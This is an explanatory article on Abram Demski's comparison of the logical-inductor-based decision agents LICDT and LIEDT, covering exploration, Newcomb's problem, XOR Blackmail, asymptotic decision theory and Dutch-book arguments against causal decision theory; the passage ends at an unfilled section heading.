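# Demski's "Comparing LICDT and LIEDT": causal and evidential decision theory built on logical inductors

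## How the two agents are built

"Comparing LICDT and LIEDT" is a post by Abram Demski from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative reader for the forum LessWrong, lists it under 21 October 2017. The post compares two idealised agents that choose their actions with a logical inductor, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. LIEDT is an attempt to build evidential decision theory (EDT) on a logical inductor, and LICDT is an attempt to do the same for causal decision theory (CDT). LIEDT takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem, a game against a predictor in which EDT is reputed to take only one. LICDT pays up in XOR Blackmail, an extortion scheme that CDT is reputed to resist.

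Both theories rank actions by expected utility, but they use different expectations. An EDT agent takes the action a with the highest E(U | A = a), the utility it would expect on learning that it had taken a. A CDT agent takes the action with the highest E(U | do(A = a)). The "do" marks an intervention, in which something sets the action from outside and only the action's effects change with it. For example, people who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who stay at home, so a visit is bad news about one's health. A patient who follows CDT ignores this news because the visit doesn't cause illness. A patient who follows EDT counts it, unless she already knows her symptoms and so learns nothing more from the visit. Much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about how often agents are in the position of that informed patient.

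Both theories need probabilities, but ordinary probability theory supplies them only for a reasoner without limits, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If such a reasoner knows its own source code and inputs, it knows what it will do. Every other action then has probability zero, and its expected utility is 0/0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same problem for agents that choose whole policies. Any policy the agent does not follow is an event of probability zero, and the obvious repairs are unsatisfactory. A good account of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, seemed like it might help, but none existed in 2015.

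### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so Pₙ(φ) = 0.5 means that on day n the reasoner will buy or sell such shares at 50 cents. A slow deductive process outputs theorems as it finds them. The traders are polynomial-time programs that read the history of prices each day and place orders. The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices.

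A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader exploits a market if its plausible net worth is bounded below but not above, where "plausible" means compatible with the theorems announced so far. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the theorem was announced it would gain 50 cents daily after risking only a fixed sum. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist, and most of their further results use the argument that if prices failed to reflect a pattern some fast program can spot, that program could exploit the market. So for large n an inductor gives about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", provided no fast method predicts the digits. These guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long the learning takes. The theorems about LIEDT and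 LICDT therefore describe where an agent ends up over a long series of similar decisions and don't guarantee anything about a single decision.

An inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down. This holds even when the sentences refer to those prices. Take a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, for some fixed p such as 0.8. If the price is clearly below 80 cents, a share of χₙ pays a dollar, so traders buy. If the price is clearly above 80 cents, the share is worthless, so traders sell. Because orders vary continuously with prices, there is a price in between at which buying and selling balance, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. The price gets so close to p that no efficient trader can predict which side of p it will fall on.

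To choose actions an agent needs expected utilities as well as probabilities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that provably picks out one number, even if nobody has yet computed the number. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

With four terms and even odds between X = 0.5 and X = 0.75, for example, the sum is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625, the ordinary average. Utilities on another bounded scale only need to be rescaled. Conditional expectations use conditional prices, Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ ∧ ψ)/Pₙ(ψ). When Pₙ(ψ) is zero, *Logical Induction* sets the conditional price to 1 for convenience in the proofs. This convention would be absurd for choosing actions, because any action the agent was certain not to take would get the highest possible expected utility.

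### Why the agent has to explore

A positive probability is not enough either, as Scott Garrabrant showed in April 2017 with a version of the "5-and-10" problem. The agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so 10 is the better choice. It takes 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and 10 otherwise. In his example, one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional bets that hold the expectation for 5 at about 0.5, the correct value, and the expectation for 10 near zero.

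A conditional bet is void if its condition fails. To bet on φ given ψ at price q, a trader buys one share of φ ∧ ψ and sells q shares of ψ. It gains 1 − q if both are true, loses q if only ψ is true, and breaks even if ψ is false. In Garrabrant's example, the agent looks at the prices and takes the 5. The wealthy trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to shift the price, and none can earn it by being right about the 10. The agent takes the 5 forever, and its market still qualifies as a logical inductor. This is a worst-case argument, which shows that some inductors have prices that mislead their agents in this way, but not how many do. Researchers often settle for such arguments because the detailed dynamics of an inductor are so hard to analyse.

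The remedy is exploration, which means that on a small share ε of rounds the agent takes an action whatever its expected utility. Bets about the 10 are then settled, and the wealthy trader loses money on its false ones. Garrabrant's amended agent takes the 5 whenever Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, takes the 10 whenever Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, and compares expectations otherwise. It converges to taking the 10 on all but a share ε of rounds. The agent has to actually explore, because if extra traders only propped up the probability of the 10 without the agent ever taking it, the misleading bets would stay void and their owner would stay rich. But exploration is dangerous, since an agent that makes many decisions and takes a terrible action on some of them may not survive long enough to learn.

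### The two decision rules

Demski's two agents follow the same procedure except for its last line. The set of available actions is A, and Aₙ = a is the statement that the agent takes action a on round n.

1. Run the inductor for n steps to obtain the prices Pₙ.
2. Look up the price of Sₙ, a sentence that is true exactly when Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.
3. If Sₙ is true, explore: take the action with the lowest Pₙ(Aₙ = a | Sₙ), the one the agent least expects of itself given that it is exploring.
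4. If Sₙ is false, LIEDT takes the action with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a). LICDT takes the action with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a ∧ Sₙ).

Sₙ is the paradoxical sentence from above with ε in place of p, so its price converges to ε. Once the price exists, anyone can check the sentence by comparing two numbers. Before then, neither the inductor nor any polynomial-time predictor can do much better than give exploration a probability of ε. The agent can therefore use the sentence like a biased coin, without any source of randomness.

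When exploring, the agent takes the action it least expects to take, which spreads exploration over all the options. If it neglected one action while exploring, the inductor would learn this and lower that action's conditional probability below the others, and the agent would then select it. In the limit, each action therefore occurs with a frequency of at least ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and ε = 0.01, that means at least one round in 200. Every action keeps a positive probability, so neither agent ever divides by zero.

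The evidential expectation pools all the rounds on which the agent takes a, whether it was exploring or had chosen a as the best action. LICDT uses only the exploration rounds, much as a randomised trial would. If a lottery decided who saw the doctor, the visitors would be no sicker than anyone else, and comparing the two groups would measure the effect of the visit. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, an EDT agent may cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will too. If the copy explores on different rounds, the agent's cooperation on an exploration round no longer provides that evidence. Conditioning on exploration therefore removes some of the correlations that make evidential and causal advice differ, but a predictor who can foresee the exploration remains correlated with it, which is why LICDT pays the blackmailer.

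Both agents are updateful. Observations enter the deductive process alongside the theorems, through special predicates for what the agent senses, so the prices reflect everything the agent has seen by the time it chooses. Updating in this way can lose the agent money, as a card game shows. Alice draws a high or a low card and may reveal it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. An agent that has updated on drawing a low card will reveal it and lose nothing. But Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a whole dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. A policy of never revealing costs 25 cents on every draw. An updateless agent would choose that policy because it decides from the standpoint it had before the draw. In 2017 nobody knew how to give a logical inductor such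 a standpoint, because its earlier beliefs do not form a prior that it could return to.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

Exploration has a precursor in agents that work with proofs instead of probabilities. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes one such agent, in the tradition of updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent can find out what a formal system such as Peano arithmetic proves about its own program A and the surrounding program U. If the system proves that A does not return some action a, the agent returns a. This step is called "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, the agent looks, for each action a, for a utility u such that the system proves "if A returns a, then U returns u".

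Without the chicken rule, proofs of that form can be worthless, because an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. Suppose a proof-based agent must choose between 5 and 10, and let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose also that the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof of P. Then finding a proof would make P true, because the agent would take the 5 and get 5, and the clause about the 10 would hold because its condition was false. This argument can be carried out in the agent's formal system, so the system proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5. This is called a spurious counterfactual, and the wealthy trader's bet is its counterpart in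 a market.

The chicken rule prevents this. If the agent found a proof that it will not take action a, it would take that action, and the formal system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on the rule, and no implication can be proved merely by refuting its first half.

Two changes turn the proof-based agent into LIEDT and LICDT. The first replaces the condition "the system proves that I will not take a" with "my inductor assigns probability less than ε to my taking a", which gives Garrabrant's amended agent. The second applies the test to the single sentence Sₙ instead of to each action. This gives Demski's version, in which one condition determines *when* to explore and another determines which action to take. The inductor version is stronger in one way. In the long run, an inductor predicts theorems as fast as any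 proof system proves them, so an agent that plays chicken against its inductor plays against all proof systems at once. The disadvantage is that this agent has to take the unwanted action on a real share of rounds, while the proof-based agent can threaten to take it without ever doing so.

One reader of Garrabrant's example questioned whether the detour was necessary. Some formulations in modal logic with a provability oracle do without a chicken rule, which the reader took as a sign that the problem lay in the approximation, not in the ideal it approximates. The objection is reasonable for 5-and-10 itself, since an inductor that respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever is already proved handles that problem correctly. But the purpose of building agents on inductors is to handle decisions where the agent can't find a proof connecting actions to utilities and has to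 generalise from experience. If it never takes an action, it has no experience of that action to generalise from.

### Where the agents came from

Neither agent was new in October 2017. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been discussing both since shortly after logical induction was developed there. LIEDT was the obvious first thing to try, and LICDT was a slight variation on it. Demski is unsure who deserves the credit, but reports that Garrabrant believes Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, may have come up with LICDT. MIRI researchers used the two agents as a baseline, or "punching bag" in Demski's phrase, for judging better proposals.

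Demski thought the baseline in Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* was probably better. It gives the traders a possible action as an input, so the market produces a separate set of beliefs for each action the agent might take. It then scores the traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Benson-Tilsen expects this scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals, and the 5-and-10 example suggests that this is because predictions about an action the agent never takes are never scored.

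The post belongs to the sequence "CDT=EDT?", which grew out of doubts that began in mid-2017. Demski examined the reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality at all, and came to reject the arguments that had seemed to favour CDT. EDT also turned out not to always do what people claimed it did in problems like Newcomb's. This led to the conjecture that the two theories are the same in the cases of primary interest. LIEDT and LICDT also gave Demski a way to test that conjecture, since both were defined exactly enough to prove theorems about them.

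## Newcomb's problem with predictors of different strength

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and has left it empty otherwise. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but against an accurate predictor, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. A textbook CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is in them, while a textbook EDT agent takes only the opaque box because one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the predictor knows anything about the choice that the agent doesn't.

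### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

In Demski's version, action 1 is one-boxing, action 2 is two-boxing, and the utility on round n is

Uₙ = 10 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 1) − I(Aₙ = 1),

where I(Aₙ = 1) is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it doesn't. A full opaque box is worth 10, and the predictor fills it with a probability equal to its estimate that the agent will one-box. The small box is worth 1, which the formula counts as a cost of leaving it behind. The predictor's estimate comes from the agent's own logical inductor, so it predicts the agent exactly as well as the agent predicts itself.

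Demski proves that LIEDT converges to two-boxing on every round when it isn't exploring. Write p for Pₙ(Aₙ = 1). The inductor can look this number up, and it stays the same whichever action one conditions on. The two conditional expectations therefore approach

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 1) = 10p − 1 and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 2) = 10p.

Both are well defined because the agent explores. Two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the agent always prefers it once the inductor's errors are small enough. (Demski's proof omits the factor of 10, but this doesn't affect the result because the same term appears on both sides.) LICDT also two-boxes, because p is equally fixed on exploration rounds.

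Habitual two-boxing greatly lowers the agent's average payoff. If the agent one-boxes on a share p of rounds and the inductor's estimate is accurate, the average payoff is 10p − p = 9p. Suppose the agent explores on 2% of rounds, split evenly between the two actions. If it two-boxes on all other rounds, p is 0.01 and it averages 0.09. If it one-boxed on them instead, p would be 0.99 and it would average 8.91. But the agent can't stay at 0.99, because it would see in its exploration rounds that two-boxing yields 9.9 and one-boxing yields 8.9.

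Garrabrant had described the same outcome six months earlier, in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem with utility (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5))/1000. The agent gets slightly more utility for taking the 10, but much more for being expected to take the 5. Reliably taking the 5 would give it about 0.105 a round, compared with about 0.01 for reliably taking the 10. The exploring agent nevertheless converges to taking the 10. Garrabrant expected the same outcome in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful imitator. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections get high utility because the imitator doesn't predict them, so the agent learns to defect. The imitator then learns to expect defection, but the agent never learns that this results from its own choices.

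### Predictors that know more

If the predictor knows the action, the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. The utility becomes 10 · I(Aₙ = 1) − I(Aₙ = 1) = 9 · I(Aₙ = 1), so one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0. Both agents learn this and one-box. A textbook CDT agent, which reasons about physical causes, takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor. LICDT one-boxes because it learns only from what happened when it explored, and this predictor foresaw the exploration too.

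Demski says in summary, without proof, that both agents one-box when the predictor is perfect and two-box when it is "fallible". Taken literally, the claim about fallible predictors is wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, and f₂ the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever 10f₁ − 1 > 10f₂, which means it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1. A predictor that is right 56% of the time about each action, including on exploration rounds, raises the chance by 0.12, so both agents one-box against it. At Nozick's stakes, 50.1% accuracy would be enough for both to one-box.

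A predictor can also be highly accurate overall without making one-boxing worthwhile. If an agent two-boxes on 99% of rounds, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, but the box is empty whatever the agent does. So "fallible" in Demski's summary has to mean "no better informed about the action than the agent is". Demski later made the same point, writing that an EDT agent can see something as correlated with its action only if that thing has more information about the action than the agent has.

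Bell, Linsefors and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary reinforcement learner can handle these versions because they fit the standard framework, in which the reward depends on the action. The problem is difficult when the predictor knows the probabilities with which the agent acts but not the resulting action.

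### Agent Simulates Predictor

The predictor may also be weaker than the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. Proof-based agents, which preceded LIEDT and LICDT, fail this problem unless they have a more powerful logic. Logical induction was attractive partly because an agent might do better merely by strongly suspecting that the more powerful logic is consistent. But Demski concedes that a version of the problem also defeats both LIEDT and LICDT.

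The failure follows from the same arithmetic. Let q be the weaker predictor's estimate that the agent will one-box. The agent can compute q, and the predictor can't foresee exploration, so the conditional expectations are 10q − 1 for one-boxing and 10q for two-boxing. The agent therefore learns to two-box, and even a weak predictor can learn to expect this. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the result with the traditional stakes, where the agent gets $1,000 on each round and misses the million.

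The same post explains how asymptotic decision theory (ADT), a later proposal that also uses logical inductors, gets the million. ADT works with "embedders", which are hypotheses in the form of functions. An embedder takes a whole agent as its input and returns the payoff that this agent would receive. The procedure has three steps:

1. Apply a "reality filter", which discards any embedder that gives the wrong expected payoff when ADT itself is the input.
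2. Among the embedders that remain, choose the one in which the best available strategy has the highest expected payoff.
3. Play that strategy.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the true embedder puts the strategy "always one-box" into every part of the environment that refers to the agent, including the part the predictor examines. The inductor's estimate of what that strategy earns therefore includes the million, and ADT converges to one-boxing. ADT doesn't need exploration because it never estimates an action's value by conditioning on that action.

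Demski suspected that the feature behind this success also prevented ADT from generalising. ADT assumes that it can get any other agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. In Demski's counterexample, two ADT agents play chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One embedder, the "spoofer", models the opponent as an ADT agent that believes it is facing whatever strategy is being tested. Against "always go straight", such an opponent learns to swerve, so going straight looks excellent. The spoofer passes the filter because it matches reality when ADT is the input. Both players therefore go straight and crash. Demski blamed the filter, and thought that a stricter one might turn ADT into something like LIEDT, which would two-box again.

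Researchers set ADT aside for some time because of this argument, which contains a mistake. As the *Improved Writeup* points out, two agents that kept crashing would keep getting less than the spoofer predicted, so the filter would eventually reject the spoofer. A follow-up by the same author, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), found that chicken is a problem for ADT after all. Under a different embedder, which models the opponent as an identical ADT agent regardless of the strategy being tested, ADT still crashes into itself in some rounds.

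ADT's original optimality theorem also turned out to be false. The *Improved Writeup* gives a counterexample in which the agent may take one of two boxes. The predictor puts $1,000 in the box it expects the agent *not* to take, and one of the boxes is shiny and worth $10 in itself. An agent that picks the best strategy for this environment alternates unpredictably between the boxes and averages about $5 a round. Always taking the plain box would have earned it about $500 a round, because the predictor would still have been forecasting the original agent's choices.

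The follow-up repairs ADT by adding a second filter. For any embedder that ADT chooses with non-negligible probability, the payoff from inserting an action must match the payoff from inserting ADT itself and conditioning on its taking that action. If the true embedder passes both filters and the inductor learns its payoffs, ADT's average shortfall against the best strategy for that embedder tends to zero. The second filter in effect requires causal and evidential expectations to agree, so ADT's guarantee depends on the same equality that Demski was investigating in LIEDT and LICDT.

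### Why the correlation disappears

Demski argues that EDT never had a clear claim to one-boxing, so the Newcomb result need not mean that LIEDT implements EDT poorly. The usual comparison gives CDT a causal model of the physical situation and lets EDT see a correlation that may not be in that model. The predictor based its forecast on past observations. If the agent also knows those observations, and perhaps its own source code, then its action tells it nothing further about the forecast. In statistical terms, this knowledge "screens off" the correlation. The remaining uncertainty is logical, because neither the agent nor the predictor has yet worked out what the observations imply, and judging EDT here requires a theory of that uncertainty. Under logical induction, the agent comes to know its own policy, and this knowledge screens off any predictor that knows no more than the agent does.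 Like the patient who already knows her symptoms, LIEDT then gets no further evidence from its action.

Decision theorists had studied a similar condition under the name of ratifiability. Richard Jeffrey introduced it in *The Logic of Decision* as a correction that would make EDT agree with CDT in the disputed cases. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows that it is going to make it. Demski writes the condition as

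a* = argmaxₐ E(U | do(A = a)), with the expectation taken after learning that A = a*.

Under the ratifiability rule, the agent first updates on its choice a*, then compares the effects of all the actions, and a* must be at least as good as every other action. Demski illustrates the appeal of this rule with a forgetful football fan who can't remember which team is his favourite but nearly always picks the right team's mug on impulse. A fan who follows CDT ignores the evidence in his impulse and buys no mug, since each is probably the wrong one. A fan who follows the ratifiability rule and learns that he will buy a certain mug concludes that it is probably the right one, so he has no reason to switch. One-boxing fails the test when the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, because an agent that is sure it will one-box is also sure that the box is full, and two-boxing then pays 1 more.

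Brian Skyrms showed that, on a reasonable interpretation, Jeffrey's ratifiable choices are the ones CDT recommends to an agent that has already updated on what it will choose. Some problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no ratifiable action. Death has gone to whichever city he predicts the agent will be in, so learning that it will choose either city gives the agent a reason to choose the other. James Joyce defends mixed equilibria for such cases, partly by separating what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. Demski follows Joyce in treating a decision as forming a state of belief about one's action. That state must be in equilibrium, and the agent may then take any action consistent with it.

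Bell and colleagues prove a parallel result for a much more ordinary kind of agent, the value-based reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p expects 10p from one-boxing and 5 + 10p from two-boxing. Its average payoff is 5 + 5p, so always one-boxing is optimal and yields 10, while always two-boxing yields 5. Bell and colleagues show that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the limit is ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, so the learner can't converge to the optimal one.

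The theorem supports Demski's diagnosis, since these learners have no logical inductor and no beliefs about their own source code. It also shows how much the result depends on exploration. If the estimates need to be accurate only for actions the agent keeps taking, the condition is weaker and one-boxing satisfies it. A learner that stopped trying two-boxing could go on one-boxing and never discover that two-boxing pays more. The theorem is weaker than Demski's in that it doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. In Death in Damascus, for example, a learner that takes its favourite action except on rare exploration rounds never settles on a policy.

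In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learner that does find the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. It ranks whole policies by their worst expected payoff over a set of hypotheses, so it doesn't rely on learned values for separate actions. The implementation is a proof of concept for simple problems with finitely many outcomes.

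### The Law of Logical Causality

Ratifiability brings EDT close to CDT, but the two still disagree when a predictor knows more than the agent. Against a perfect predictor, ratifiable EDT one-boxes and ratifiable CDT two-boxes. In Death in Damascus, CDT flees half the time as if Death might guess wrong, even though Death also foresees how the agent's randomising will turn out.

Shortly before comparing LICDT and LIEDT, Demski proposed the Law of Logical Causality to close this gap by changing CDT. Under this law, if conditioning on an event changes the agent's probability for its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. Learning that a perfect predictor has filled the box makes the agent certain that it will one-box, so it treats the contents as an effect of its action, and CDT one-boxes. A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent fills the box at random,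 with a probability the agent already knows. Learning that this predictor has filled the box doesn't change the agent's probability of one-boxing, so the agent treats the contents as fixed, and CDT two-boxes.

Under this law, something can correlate with an action without being an effect of it. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent that knows what it has decided learns nothing more about its action from finding out whether it has the lesion, so the lesion remains a cause. The agent doesn't have to be certain of its action. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an equally clever friend can't know which move they will make, because leaning towards any move is a reason to change it. Demski argues that knowing the state of one's deliberation, with accurate probabilities for each move, is enough to screen off the other influences.

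LICDT obeys the law even though the law is not built into it, because it treats anything that varies with its action on exploration rounds as an effect of that action. If a predictor foresees the exploration, LICDT cannot learn that the predictor acted first. Demski called the law rough and said it needed to be formalised. A causal decision theorist could also reject the law, because a prediction made yesterday is not physically an effect of today's choice.

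### The Dutch book against CDT

A later argument by Demski challenges that reply. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) had found "implementability" the hardest premise of the earlier case to accept. This premise is an assumption about what an agent's randomisation achieves when it adopts a mixed strategy. Demski published the new argument in 2019 and tightened it in 2020. It relies on a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

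A bookmaker can take money from a CDT agent that faces a perfect predictor and one-boxes with probability 0.01, even if the bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't. The agent regards the contents of the box as fixed, so it thinks one-boxing would yield 10 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.9, but its conditional expectation for one-boxing is 9. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays U + 0.9 if the agent one-boxes and nothing otherwise. By the agent's ordinary probabilities, the bet is worth 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.099, so it pays 0.05 for it. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.025. The agent now evaluates its options causally. It expects U to be −0.9 if it one-boxes, so it expects the bet to pay nothing whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. It sells and is 0.025 poorer. The same construction works for any action that has positive probability and whose causal and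 conditional expectations differ.

The Dutch book requires the action to have positive probability. The possible loss shrinks in proportion to that probability, and an agent that is certain it won't take an action can't lose money on it this way. One reader objected that an agent that explores can also avoid the loss. Such an agent chooses to two-box and sell the bet, but on 1% of rounds exploration overrides this choice, and the agent one-boxes while still holding the bet. It then collects 9.9. Averaged over all rounds, it gains about 0.074, so the bookmaker loses. Demski accepted that this agent escapes the Dutch book but held that CDT as a standard of advice does not, because it recommends selling the bet back whichever action the agent considers, and so recommends a sure loss. That reply will persuade only those who think a decision theory should give good advice to agents that don't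 follow it.

Another reader observed that adding a bet can change which action is best, and so change the conditional expectation the bet was meant to exploit. Demski proposed making the bets small compared with the other stakes. A third objection was that the agent can reasonably change its mind once it knows what it will do. Demski answered that the agent learns nothing new between the two offers, and that an agent that can foresee selling the bet in every case should never have bought it.

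The philosophical literature contains similar arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which CDT's recommendation loses money in expectation, and extend it to a Dutch book over time. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses a related case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz also reports a view that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past, so that even EDT takes both boxes. This would also make the causal and evidential expectations agree, but by changing the evidential one, so a Dutch book that exploits the difference between them can't by itself show which one should change.

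By April 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski held that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, but that an agent should not compute its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. The post shows how hard it is for an agent to learn this equality. In its example, an inductor prices counterfactual statements directly. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. One group of traders bets on physical causality, under which one-boxing yields 10p and two-boxing yields 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the $10 is there. Another group bets on logical causality, under which one-boxing yields $10 and two-boxing yields $1. When p is 0.5, the first group expects $5 from one-boxing and $6 from two-boxing, while the second group is right about whichever action the agent takes.

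The logical traders still don't get rich. When the agent one-boxes and receives $10, the physical traders conclude that two-boxing would have yielded $11. They dominate the market, and nothing refutes them. If the bets had been conditional, those on two-boxing would have been void, and the logical traders would have profited from the bets that counted. LICDT gets this benefit because it conditions on exploration. Demski left open how to design counterfactual bets with the same benefit. Sam Eisenstat, who had long favoured a more permissive theory of counterfactuals, suggested that the physical traders' belief might be reasonable for an agent who thinks the predictor rewards one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment.

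Even a complete solution would not recover the money that LIEDT loses in the original theorem. Against a predictor that knows no more than the agent, two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation, so any theory that avoids the Dutch book must two-box. Demski called this consequence "unfortunate".

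## XOR Blackmail and the later correction

XOR Blackmail is meant to favour CDT, unlike Newcomb's problem, the standard case in which EDT earns more than CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* introduced it as "Evidential Blackmail". An AI that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks the AI for $100 million, but only if either there is a scandal or the AI will pay, and not both. The message explains all this.

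An EDT agent that receives the message pays because, given the message, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't affect whether the scandal happened. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) retold the story with a house that may have termites and named it XOR Blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

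Knowing what it will do helps an EDT agent in the Smoking Lesion problem, but not in XOR Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent pays even if it knows that it will. It then believes that the house is sound, but it still expects termites conditional on refusing. Only an agent that gives paying a probability of exactly zero avoids this, because it can't condition on paying.

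### Why LICDT pays

In Demski's version, a disaster Dₙ strikes on 1% of rounds, in a pattern the agent can't predict, and costs 2. The researcher asks for 1. Writing Aₙ = 1 for paying, the utility is

Uₙ = −2 · I(Dₙ) − I(Aₙ = 1),

and the letter arrives exactly when one of Dₙ and Aₙ = 1 is true but not both. Demski proves that LICDT converges to paying whenever it receives a letter and isn't exploring. The agent has already updated on the letter when it chooses, so it consults the exploration rounds on which a letter came. If it paid on such a round, there was no disaster and it got −1. If it refused, there was a disaster and it got −2. The inductor learns both values, and paying looks better by 1. LIEDT pays too, since the same two values hold on every round with a letter.

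Exploration was supposed to remove such correlations, and over all exploration rounds it does. Disasters are equally common whether the agent would pay or refuse. But the researcher also foresees the exploratory choices and uses them to decide which rounds bring a letter. If a clerk in a randomised trial of a useless pill kept only the files of treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who didn't, the pill would look like a perfect cure. The rounds from which LICDT learns how to respond to letters are selected in the same way.

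Demski adds that both agents refuse if the blackmailer is fallible. Like the claim about Newcomb's predictor, this is too broad, because a well-informed blackmailer can make mistakes and still get paid. Suppose the blackmailer predicts each action with 99.5% accuracy, including on exploration rounds, and the errors are independent of the disaster. After a letter, refusing then costs 1.34 on average and paying costs about 1, so both agents pay. At 99% accuracy, refusing costs 1 and paying costs 1.0002, so both refuse by a narrow margin. The accuracy needed to make the agents pay is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because disasters are rare, so even a low error rate can make mistaken letters outnumber those that accompany a real disaster.

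### What paying costs

An agent that always pays gets a letter on the 99% of rounds without a disaster and loses 1 each time. It loses 2 on the other 1%, so it averages −1.01. (Demski's formula gives −1.02 because it also subtracts the payment on disaster rounds, when this agent gets no letter.) An agent that never pays gets letters only when disaster has struck, and averages −0.02. Paying does not prevent disasters and, as Soares and Levinstein observe, only changes when the letter is sent.

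Among agents who receive the letter, those who pay lose 1 and those who refuse lose 2, which a defender of EDT can cite in favor of paying. But payers receive the letter on 99% of rounds, and refusers on 1%. Whether paying is a mistake therefore depends on whether one compares agents who have received the letter or agents who might receive it. The second comparison seems the better guide to designing an agent, since the designer bears the losses from every round.

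Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept XOR Blackmail as evidence that EDT tells agents to pay for good news instead of good outcomes, but they offer a case without an exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and it is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he will choose the same way each time. If he refuses, a red light makes torture 90% likely. If he pays, the red light he sees may be rigged, so the probability is lower, and EDT tells him to pay. This verdict relies on a disputed view of how to update after memory loss, and Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly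 change it.

### Demski's correction

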